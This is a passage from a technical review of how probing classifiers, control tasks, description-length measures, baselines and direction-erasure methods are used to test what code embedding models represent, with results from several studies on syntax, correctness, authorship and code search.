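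Finally, the probe itself may learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A probe that could recover the source code from the vectors and simulate it would predict the code's behaviour even if the model had only stored the text.

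### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a second task that it can only memorise. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each English word, out of 45 tags, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag *C*(*v*) for each distinct word *v* and gave it to every occurrence of that word:

$$y_i^{\text{control}}=C(x_i),\qquad \text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

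Grammar does not help the probe predict random tags, so it has to identify which word a vector came from and memorise that word's tag. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test tokens whose words also occur in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left the real accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, which was the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off units during training. It did not reliably raise selectivity.

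In an invented example, a probe predicts whether a function returns a string. Of the 1,000 functions in the test set, 900 have a name, such as `fmt` or `parse`, that also occurs in the training set. For the control task, a coin flip decides the label for each name, and all functions with that name get that label.

| Illustrative probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
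| Linear | 88% | 62% | 26 points |
| One hidden layer | 91% | 87% | 4 points |

The highest expected control score is 95%, from getting all 900 functions with familiar names right and half of the other 100. The nonlinear probe scores close to this, so it could have got many of the real labels right by remembering that functions named `fmt` return strings. Its 91% is therefore weaker evidence about the vectors than the linear probe's 88%. Selectivity does not prove that the nonlinear probe memorised names, but a lookup table that gives the usual answer for each name would show how many of the real labels memorising can get right. If the table scored 90%, the probe's 91% would be only slightly better than memorising.

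Whole-snippet vectors need a control built on something that recurs across snippets, such as the name, author or repository. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from different positions in a chain of reasoning and built two controls on position. One gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves whatever a probe could learn from position alone. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

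Selectivity also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers suggests that the vectors matter too. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer's vectors.

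Selectivity guards against a probe that memorises its labels, but it doesn't rule out one that detects a correlate of the property, which is a more serious problem for code search. If functions that return strings tend to be longer, a probe that detects length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

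### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is for a probe to predict the labels, as well as how often it is right. In their setup, two people have the vectors, and one must send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. A probe that predicts well reduces the bits needed for the labels, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

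The simpler of their two methods, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With *K* classes, blocks that end at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ, and a probe θᵢ trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid\mathbf x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

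The following invented example has 1,000 functions and two classes, so sending the labels without a probe would cost 1,000 bits.

| Labels sent | Probe's training examples | Bits per label, real | Bits per label, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total bits | | 420 | 740 |

The probe needs far more examples to start predicting the control labels than the real ones, because it learns a rule for the real labels early but has to learn the control labels name by name.

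The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid\mathbf x_i)$$

Here α is a distribution over weights that both people agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training produces. The first term grows as β moves away from α and becomes more precise, so a complicated probe needs a longer code. The second term is the expected code length of the labels.

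On ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, a probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random control tags, so the random tags looked easier by accuracy. But the description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was never shorter for the random tags.

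A probe can still produce a short description of the labels by exploiting a correlate such as function length. The blocks also need as much care as a train-test split. If near copies of a function fall in different blocks, the probe can encode the later copies in fewer bits because it has already trained on the earlier ones.

### The neuron-redundancy study

Memorising works especially well on code because code is repetitive. *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapted selectivity to models of code. Its linear probe classified each token in Python code as one of 44 types. The probe was 99% accurate on the vectors of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learned from the flow of data between variables. But it also reached 77% and 78%, respectively, on control labels.

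Sharma and colleagues responded by dropping tokens that can have only one type, such as `=` and brackets, which left names, keywords, strings and numbers. They trained the probe on web-development code, tested it on machine-learning code, and removed any token that occurred in both. They later extended the study in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (2024), which uses a similar filter for Java.

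| Data | Model | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 44 classes | CodeBERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Python, 44 classes | GraphCodeBERT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Python, filtered, 4 classes | CodeBERT | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Python, filtered, 4 classes | GraphCodeBERT | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Java, filtered, 6 classes | CodeBERT | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Java, filtered, 6 classes | GraphCodeBERT | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

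(The paper prints 0.64 for GraphCodeBERT on the filtered Python data, but its two accuracies differ by 0.54.)

Selectivity jumps on the Python data mostly because no probe can do better than chance on the control labels when no test token occurs in training. With four equal classes, chance is about 0.25. The 0.91 accuracy is now stronger evidence about the model, because the probe can't have memorised the test tokens. It may still have relied on spelling, since quotation marks identify a string and digits identify a number.

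In the main experiment, Sharma and colleagues measured how many neurons the probes needed, where a neuron is one entry in a model's vectors. Each model had 9,984 neurons, 768 in each of 13 layers. The researchers discarded neurons by keeping only the lower layers, by keeping one neuron from each group that rose and fell together, and by keeping the neurons with the largest weights in the probe. They then trained a new probe on the remaining neurons. For Python token types in CodeBERT, 29 neurons gave 94.2% accuracy, against 91.5% for all 9,984. According to the extended study, which covered seven models and four tasks, over 95% of neurons were redundant for those tasks.

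"Redundant" neurons here are ones that a probe can do without. The model may still need them, including for other tasks. The result is also uninformative for code search, one of the four tasks, in which the probe judged whether a description matched a snippet. Removing most of the neurons didn't reduce accuracy there because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, ranging from 46.5% to 54.1% across the seven models with all the neurons included.

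### Splitting by problem, author or repository

A random split is unsafe when the examples include groups of related code. Solutions to the same programming problem share constants, input formats and vocabulary, so a probe trained on some of them can label the others by identifying the problem. When Sun and colleagues probed for algorithm tags such as "dynamic programming", they avoided this by keeping all solutions to a problem in the same part of the split. The split should be by author if the labels might follow personal style, and by repository if they might follow a project's conventions.

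*GREPO* (2026), a benchmark for locating bugs, trains probes to predict properties such as a function's top-level directory. It splits the files, classes and functions in each repository 80/20 at random, so functions from one file can end up in both the training and test sets. A probe could then predict the directory from vocabulary that the file's functions share. Splitting by file would better test the claim that the embeddings encode the code's structure.

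Karmakar and Robbes applied the same idea to single tokens. For example, a probe might learn the category of primitive types from `int` and `double` and be tested on `float` and `short`, so it has to rely on what primitive types have in common.

A probe can still rely on a shortcut when the training and test data are strictly separated. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes on one programming benchmark to predict whether programs were correct, then tested them on another. The predictions transferred, but largely because the probes recognised problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at telling correct from incorrect programs for the same problem.

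Comparing examples within a problem removes that advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, while a baseline using output probabilities and features of the question did so in 52%. For code search, each pair could be a correct function and a copy with one wrong constant, such as snippet A with 100 in place of 60. The two have identical names and nearly identical lengths, so the probe has few other differences to use.

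### The baselines every probe needs

The first comparison, as with attention maps, is with an untrained copy of the model, because random layers still pass on a lot of information about their input. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on parts of speech when the layers above the word vectors were random, and 97.2% when they were trained. Training made more difference to predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, raising the score from 79.9% to 89.7%. A model trained on something else is also a useful comparison. Karmakar and Robbes included BERT, which was trained on English text, and found it competitive with the code models on some tasks. For a code search model, a comparison with the same network before its search training would show what that training added.

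A bag-of-words classifier trained on the code shows how much vocabulary can explain. It might predict the direction of a time conversion very well, because `divmod` tends to appear in one direction and `split` in the other. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared this kind of baseline with a probe that predicts which capabilities a request to a language model calls for. On the main test, the probe classified 94.0% of requests correctly and the bag-of-words classifier 83.3%. On requests with deliberately misleading words, they scored 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe therefore picked up more than vocabulary, but its drop of more than 30 points suggests that surface cues contributed to its score on the main test.

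The third baseline is length, both alone and combined with any other simple features that might matter. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, prompt length and the depth of the required proof reached an AUC of 0.686, against 0.758 for the model's states. When one probe combines the vectors and the simple features to test whether the vectors improve on those features, the simple features can get too little weight. In that study, the vectors had 24,576 dimensions, and the handful of simple features received 0.011% of the weight in one part of the data. Compressing the vectors before adding the simple features fixed the problem.

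### What a result permits one to say

Suppose a linear probe on a model's final embeddings correctly identifies the direction of 90% of conversions, on unseen problems and with neutral names. Suppose also that the baselines (the untrained model, a bag of words and length) all score below 65%, and that the probe does well within matched pairs. We could then reasonably conclude that the embeddings contain linearly readable information about direction, that much of it came from training, and that vocabulary and length don't account for it.

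The claim covers only this property in this kind of function. Evidence for many such properties would be needed to support the statement that a model represents what code does, and whether the ranking uses any of them is a separate question. The result also doesn't rule out memorisation by the model. The split keeps test functions out of the probe's training data, but the model's own training data may have included them, together with a docstring that stated the direction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude such exposure for their 14 models.

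A negative result needs evidence that the probe could have succeeded. Di Cicco also tested whether a model's states show that it is about to repair a failed program, but only 14 first repairs had worked, too few to draw a conclusion in either direction with 2,560 dimensions. A good check is to run the same probe, with the same number of examples, on a property that the vectors are known to contain. Another is to plot accuracy against the amount of training data. If accuracy is still rising at the end of the curve, the probe needs more data.

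If a linear probe fails these tests and a nonlinear one succeeds, the embeddings contain the information, but cosine similarity to a single query probably cannot separate the two kinds of function. If both probes fail on the final embeddings despite ample data, but succeed on comparable properties, the model very likely cannot rank snippets by the tested property.

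## What probes have found in code models

Probes can recover syntax from almost every code model that researchers have tested. Results on what the code computes are weaker, and they are harder to compare because studies use "semantic" for quite different tasks.

### Syntax and behaviour in early models

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) trained linear probes for eight properties on five models of code and on BERT. The probes did best on syntax and on rules about variables. One task was to predict where a token sits in the syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from a program, and the lowest error rate was 1.1%. For another, the researchers inserted a line that prints a variable, and the probe had to predict whether an earlier declaration covered that line. With CodeT5, a model trained partly to predict variable names, the probe was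 wrong 1.4% of the time. However, Karmakar and Robbes point out that always answering "yes" is right about 90% of the time, which makes this task easier than it looks.

The probes did much worse on behaviour. Troshin and Chirkova collected 934 Python submissions to one easy problem on the programming contest site Codeforces. The problem amounts to checking whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. Codeforces had accepted 550 of the submissions and rejected 384, and the probe had to tell the accepted ones from the rejected ones. Troshin and Chirkova treat this as a test of semantic equivalence, since all the accepted programs compute the same thing.

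Probes on CodeT5 and PLBART, another model trained on code, were wrong 22.5% to 24.6% of the time, depending on the model and its size. Always answering "accepted" would be wrong 41% of the time, so the vectors contain some useful information. But a bag-of-words classifier and a probe on BERT did nearly as well, so that information may be little more than vocabulary. The test is also small enough that chance alone could move these error rates by about three percentage points either way.

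Further training can remove information that a probe could previously extract from a model. Probes on PLBART did worse after Troshin and Chirkova trained it to detect duplicate or defective code. A probing result for a general code model may therefore not hold for a search model built from it.

Karmakar and Robbes used larger, balanced datasets for their 15 tasks and came to a more pessimistic view. These are the accuracies for six of the tasks, in per cent:

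| What the probe had to find | Chance | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled type name | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 |
| The category of a keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 |
| Two neighbouring tokens in the wrong order | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| A keyword replaced by a random one | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| The number of independent paths through a method | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 |
| The number of distinct operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 |

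Code models clearly beat BERT on single tokens and their order, but only slightly on counting and on the structure of a whole method. Three of the eight code models did worse than BERT overall. On the counting tasks, probes could often distinguish zero from nonzero counts, but not two from three.

Some of this weakness may come from the probing method. The probes read only one summary token per layer, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by close to 5% on average, so more examples might have raised it further. None of the 15 tasks tests what a method computes, and the tasks on incorrect code mostly involve errors that a compiler would catch. Snippets A and B both run without errors, so these results don't show whether a model can tell the two conversions apart.

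Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, objected to the use of linear probes. Instead of training a classifier, they grouped the vectors of token pairs into clusters, each with a single label. If a property needs more clusters than it has labels, the model stores it in a form that a linear probe can't fully read. They report this for every model and task, although in their tables several models form exactly five clusters for five labels. Troshin and Chirkova's results partly support this objection. Replacing the linear probes with a small neural network changed little on most tasks, but it helped a lot in predicting how data flows between variables.

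Anand and colleagues also found that models represent relations between keywords and identifiers poorly. They measured how accurately the clusters predict the distance between a keyword and an identifier in the syntax tree. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy fell from 0.79 for the closest pairs to 0.49 for the most distant.

Probes still detect syntax easily in newer models. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), linear probes identified 24 syntactic concepts with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 layers of a Qwen model. But each concept has its own keyword, such as `while` or `try`, so a probe that only detected the keyword would do just as well.

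### Comparing programs with their descriptions

Naik and colleagues asked a question closer to code search: does CodeBERT place two programs close together when their descriptions have similar meanings? Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, borrowed a method from neuroscience that needs no trained classifier. They embedded each program with CodeBERT and each problem description with BERT. For every pair of problems, they then measured how far apart the two programs were and how far apart the two descriptions were. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

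$$\mathrm{RS}=\rho\big(\{1-s(\mathbf c_i,\mathbf c_j)\},\ \{1-s(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf d_j)\}\big)$$

Here **c** is a program's vector, **d** is a description's vector, *s* is the similarity between two vectors, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. An invented example with three problems shows how it works.

| Pair of problems | Descriptions | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
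|---|---|---|---|
| Sort numbers, sort words | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sort words, parse a date | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sort numbers, parse a date | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The correct programs score 1 because the distances between them are in the same order as the distances between the descriptions. For the wrong programs, the first two pairs are swapped in that order, which lowers the score to 0.5. Each score is for a whole set of programs, not a single program.

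Naik and colleagues tested CodeBERT on 255 contest problems, each with a correct and a wrong submission in six programming languages. They concluded that pre-training doesn't give CodeBERT semantic grounding, because its scores were low at every layer and in every language. They also concluded that it robustly distinguishes correct from incorrect code, because correct submissions scored higher than wrong ones in every language.

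Both results can hold because one is about how high the scores are and the other is about the difference between scores for correct and wrong programs. If correct programs scored 0.06 and wrong ones 0.04 (invented figures), both scores would be low, but the gap could still be consistent. Such a gap would not mean that CodeBERT could be used to pick the correct program from a pair. It might also come from something other than behaviour, since wrong submissions could be unfinished more often, or come from less experienced programmers whose code looks different.

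The low scores are also ambiguous. For that measurement, Naik and colleagues gave CodeBERT the description together with the code, so even a model that ignored the code and represented only the description could have scored well. CodeBERT's low scores may therefore partly reflect a difference in how CodeBERT and BERT arrange any text, and not only a failure to understand code.

The most important result for search comes from Naik and colleagues, who trained CodeBERT further on code search. Its scores rose sharply, even with few examples, and were highest at the second-to-last layer, but they rose equally for correct and wrong submissions. This would be expected if search training mainly taught the model to match vocabulary, because a wrong attempt at a problem uses much the same words as a correct one. Naik and colleagues also suspect that the model learned surface form rather than meaning.

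### Correctness in larger language models

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a representation of correctness in four language models that write code. They showed each model a task with a correct solution and the same task with an incorrect one, then subtracted one hidden state from the other. They found the main direction in which such pairs differ and scored new solutions by their position along it. These scores identified correct solutions better than the model's stated confidence or the probability it assigned to each solution.

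A follow-up study, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested how much this depends on the method, the prompt and the data, with four candidate solutions per task. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use external libraries, the best set-up picked a correct solution 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The score for one model, Mistral-7B, fell from 73.5% to 36.3% when the direction was learned from a different benchmark, with the rest of the set-up unchanged. It fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, when the direction was learned from tasks written by a language model.

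Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues suspected that irrelevant differences between correct and incorrect solutions were the cause, so they made pairs that differ by a single fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind very well, but it did not work for ranking the benchmark's ordinary candidate solutions.

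These models also have an advantage over a code search model because they read the task and the solution together. A search model computes a snippet's embedding before it receives a query, so the embedding can represent what the snippet does but not whether it is correct for that query. The useful test for search is therefore whether programs that do the same thing have similar embeddings.

### Function and authorship in 14 embedding models

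Sun and colleagues tested 14 embedding models released between 2022 and 2025, four built for code and ten for general text. They compared how well each model represents a program's purpose with how well it represents the way its author wrote it.

One study began with probes for function and style. The function probe used 3,712 programming contest problems from Codeforces, each with one solution in C++, one in Java and one in Python. It was trained to predict each problem's tags from 37 options, such as "greedy" and "dynamic programming". The style probe used submissions to another contest, Google Code Jam, by the 50 most prolific authors in each language, and was trained to predict who wrote each submission.

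The next tests measured retrieval using cosine similarity, without a probe. In the function test, the query was a solution in one language, and the model searched all the solutions in the other two languages. Only solutions to the same problem counted as correct. In the author test, the model searched code in the query's language for other work by the same person.

The table shows eight of the models, with F1 scores averaged over the three languages.

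| Model | Tags (F1) | Author (F1) | Same problem (Hit@10) | Same author (Hit@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Large | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.865 | 0.601 |
| CodeR | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.991 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.942 | 0.413 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.142 | 0.973 |
| TE3-Large | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.500 | 0.948 |
| UniXcoder | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.126 | 0.888 |
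| BGE-M3 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.184 | 0.957 |

Models that did well on function tended to do badly on authorship. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two was −0.473 in probing (95% confidence interval about −0.80 to +0.08) and −0.932 in retrieval (about −0.98 to −0.79). The probing result is weak evidence because there were only 14 models and the interval includes zero. The two retrieval tests used different collections of code, so the negative correlation there must come from the models rather than from same-author results pushing same-problem results out of the top ten.

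A correlation across existing models can't establish that improving one property inherently compromises the other, or that a single universal representation of code "remains out of reach", as Sun and colleagues conclude. Doubao-Large had the highest average score for tags and still identified authors with an F1 of 0.92, and TE3-Large beat UniXcoder on all four measures. The pattern could also come from training data, if the models that do well on function are the ones whose developers trained them to match solutions to the same problem.

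Whether a model was built for code is a poor guide to how well it finds code that solves the same problem. UniXcoder, which was built for code, came last at this task, while Qwen3-8B, a general text model, came second. Within the Qwen3 family, same-problem Hit@10 rose from 0.942 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.990 at 4 billion, then barely changed at 8 billion.

The tag scores are hard to interpret on their own. The probes had a hidden layer, and the paper reports no control tasks, so their selectivity is unknown. The paper also doesn't compare the scores with a bag-of-words baseline. This matters because contest programmers routinely name an array `dp` when they use dynamic programming, so a probe could predict that tag from the name alone.

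The probes also used only each model's final embedding, which may contain less information about tags than earlier layers do. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes predicted problem tags best from layers a little past the middle of two code-writing models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, and gradually less well from later layers.

### Equal probe scores, unequal search results

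A probe score can't substitute for a search result. Llama-Embed-8B and Qwen3-0.6B have almost the same average tag score (0.451 and 0.454), but when they searched for the same problem in another language, Llama-Embed-8B succeeded 14.2% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B succeeded 94.2% of the time.

For example, suppose a model's vectors have two entries. The first records which way a function converts, and the second records whether its names are descriptive.

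| | Snippet A | Snippet B | Snippet C | cos(A, B) | cos(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | (1, −5) | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Model 2 | (5, 1) | (−5, 1) | (5, −1) | −0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe can identify the direction of the conversion perfectly in either model by checking the sign of the first entry. This entry is small in Model 1, but the probe can give it a large weight. Cosine similarity has no such weights, so the largest entries dominate the result. Model 1 places A next to the inverse function B, which has similar names, while Model 2 places A next to C, which does the same thing as A.

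The real comparison is less clean because tags and problems are different targets. Hundreds of unrelated problems share the tag "greedy", so a model could represent tags well without being able to match solutions to the same problem. A model could also match solutions without representing the algorithm. Contest problems prescribe the exact output, so solutions in different languages often share strings such as "YES" and constants such as 1000000007. (The paper's overview describes the retrieval test as matching problem tags, but its method counts only solutions to the same problem.)

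The authorship results avoid this difficulty because both tests measure how well authors can be matched to programs in the same data. Probes identified authors about equally well from BGE-M3 (F1 of 0.93) and Doubao-Large (0.92). In retrieval, BGE-M3 found another program by the same author 95.7% of the time and Doubao-Large 60.1%. Both models encode authorship, but it affects similarity much more in BGE-M3.

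These pairs are exceptions to the general pattern. Across the 14 models, average tag scores and same-problem Hit@10 have a correlation of 0.89, calculated from the published tables. So probe scores are a fair guide to which models will match programs by function, but they can be badly misleading for a particular model.

Guessing would also produce very different scores in the two retrieval tests. In the function test, only 2 of the 7,424 solutions searched were correct, so ten random results would include a correct one about 0.3% of the time. Llama-Embed-8B's 14.2% is low but far above that. In the author test, which had 50 authors, ten random results would include one by the right person about 18% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored 32.3%, less than twice the rate expected from guessing.

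Even a Hit@10 of 0.99 on this test doesn't show that a model is good at code search. The queries were programs, not requests in ordinary language, so the test doesn't measure how well a model matches such requests to code. Contest solutions are also short and self-contained, unlike most code in a company's repository. They are public too, so a model may have memorised during training that two of them belong together.

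### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

Sun and colleagues rewrote programs without changing their behaviour to find out what changes an embedding. They took 100 short programs in each of the three languages and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five ways, at three strengths, giving 4,500 pairs. They kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and a second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed that it made the requested change and preserved the program's function. They also inspected a fifth of the rewrites by hand.

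They measured each rewrite's effect as 100 × (1 − cosine), using the embeddings of the original and the rewritten program. A model that represented only behaviour would score 0 throughout. These are the shifts for the strongest rewrites:

| Rewrite | Average of 14 models | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow, such as `for` to `while` | 5.8 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| Data and declarations | 8.6 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
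| Layout, comments and local names | 10.6 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Splitting or merging helper functions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 24.4 |
| Adding code that has no effect | 17.1 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

Changes to control flow moved the embeddings least in all 14 models. Adding useless code, such as a branch that never runs, moved them most in every model except TE3-Small, where changes to helper functions had a slightly larger effect. The embeddings of all these models therefore reflect code that makes no difference to the result. One of the five categories of change mixes renaming with changes to layout and comments, so unlike the anonymisation benchmarks, it can't isolate the effect of names.

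Sun and colleagues found that when helper functions changed, the average shift was 5.5 for the five models best at finding the same problem and 11.5 for the five worst. They take this as evidence that models which retrieve by function are less sensitive to how code is written.

The link doesn't hold for every model. E5-Base moved less than CodeR under all five kinds of strong rewrite, but it found the same problem only 14.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% for CodeR. This is partly because models spread their vectors out by different amounts. If unrelated programs typically have a cosine of 0.8 in one model, they are 20 points apart, and a 10-point shift covers half that distance. In a model where their cosine is typically 0.2, they are 80 points apart, and the same shift covers only an eighth of the distance. Dividing each shift by the model's typical distance between unrelated programs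 would make the models easier to compare.

The small shifts for control flow have two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues suggest that models represent what a loop does rather than how it is written. But the shifts would also be small if models barely represented loops and conditions. An edit that makes a loop stop one step early would distinguish these explanations, since it should move the embedding under the first and leave it almost unchanged under the second. All 4,500 rewrites preserve behaviour, so the experiment includes no such edits.

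## Testing whether the ranking uses what a probe finds

A probe learns its own weights for the entries of a vector and cosine similarity does not, so a probe can detect a property that barely affects the ranking. Testing whether the ranking depends on the property requires changing the representation and ranking the snippets again. Few researchers have tried this on code search models, so most of the evidence below comes from text retrievers, general language models and a model that generates code.

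### Erasing a direction

The simplest intervention removes one direction from every snippet's embedding. It starts from a linear probe for the property. Dividing the probe's weights **w** by their length gives a vector **u** of length 1, which points the way the property varies. Each snippet's vector **v** then becomes

$$\mathbf v'=\mathbf v-(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf u)\,\mathbf u$$

The number **v** · **u** measures how far **v** extends along **u**. After the subtraction, **v**′ · **u** is zero for every snippet, so the old probe gives the same answer for all of them. The system then ranks the edited snippets against the original queries. Editing the queries as well would not change the order, because each query's component along **u** is already multiplied by zero.

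In the following invented example, the first entry of each vector records which way a function converts, and the other two represent everything else. In both models, a probe can read the direction of conversion perfectly from the sign of the first entry. Here **u** is (1, 0, 0), so erasure sets that entry to zero. The query is "convert seconds to time", so A should rank above B.

| | Query | Snippet A | Snippet B | Cosines before (A, B) | Cosines after (A, B) |
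|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.71 |
| Model Y | (2, 3, 6) | (1, 4, 8) | (−1, 8, 4) | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.96, 0.77 |

Without the first entry, Model X switches from ranking A above B to ranking B above A. Model Y ranks A first either way, but the gap between the two snippets shrinks from 0.25 to 0.19 without the entry, so the direction affects Model Y's scores but not its ranking in this example. A real test would count how many rankings change over many queries.

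Any edit to a vector can change a ranking, so the result should be compared with that of erasing a random direction. In Model X, erasing the third entry instead leaves A well ahead (0.89 against 0.30). This control is weak with real embeddings because a random direction in 768 dimensions carries on average only 1/768 of a vector's squared length. Erasing it does almost nothing, so nearly any direction along which the embeddings vary a lot will seem important by comparison. A stricter control is to erase the direction of an unrelated property that a probe detects equally well.

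### Amnesic probing

One erasure is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property in other directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied INLP to BERT's final vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

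With the words visible in the input, BERT predicted them correctly 94% of the time. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered that to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after removing the same number of random directions, so BERT's word prediction seemed to use parts of speech. It did not seem to use the markers for where a phrase begins. A probe found these markers with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common label, but removing them left word prediction at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered prediction accuracy, though six is too few to establish much.

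Elazar and colleagues added a second control. They gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, which record each word's grammatical role. INLP had removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to erase those labels.

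### The objection from correlated information

A probe may rely on correlates of a property, so erasing the probe's direction, **u**, can erase those correlates too. If the probe for the direction of the conversion puts some weight on entries that record `divmod`, which is more common in one direction of conversion, erasing **u** will remove part of that record. If the model ranks by vocabulary, its ranking will then change, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the model uses the direction of the conversion.

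Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use entries that are only correlated with a property, even when the property's own entries are enough for a perfect probe. Training favours using both because this moves the hardest examples further from the probe's decision boundary. The researchers then ran INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the property at all. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP should have made no difference, but it reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the property and the correct answer were correlated in the data. Stopping INLP early did not reliably help, and in a synthetic task it left the classifier depending more on the property than it had before INLP.

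The contradiction task was the exception, because the classifier still did better than guessing when the property and the answer were uncorrelated. This suggests that the most direct remedy for code search is to find **u** from functions in which `divmod`, `split` and the other telltale words are equally common in both directions.

Another remedy is to erase less. Mean projection takes its directions from the differences between class averages, one per class, so it needs no repeated probes. *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that stops any linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. For a property with two values, its formula can be written as

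$$\mathbf v'=\mathbf v-\frac{\mathbf d^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf v-\boldsymbol\mu)}{\mathbf d^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf d}\;\mathbf d$$

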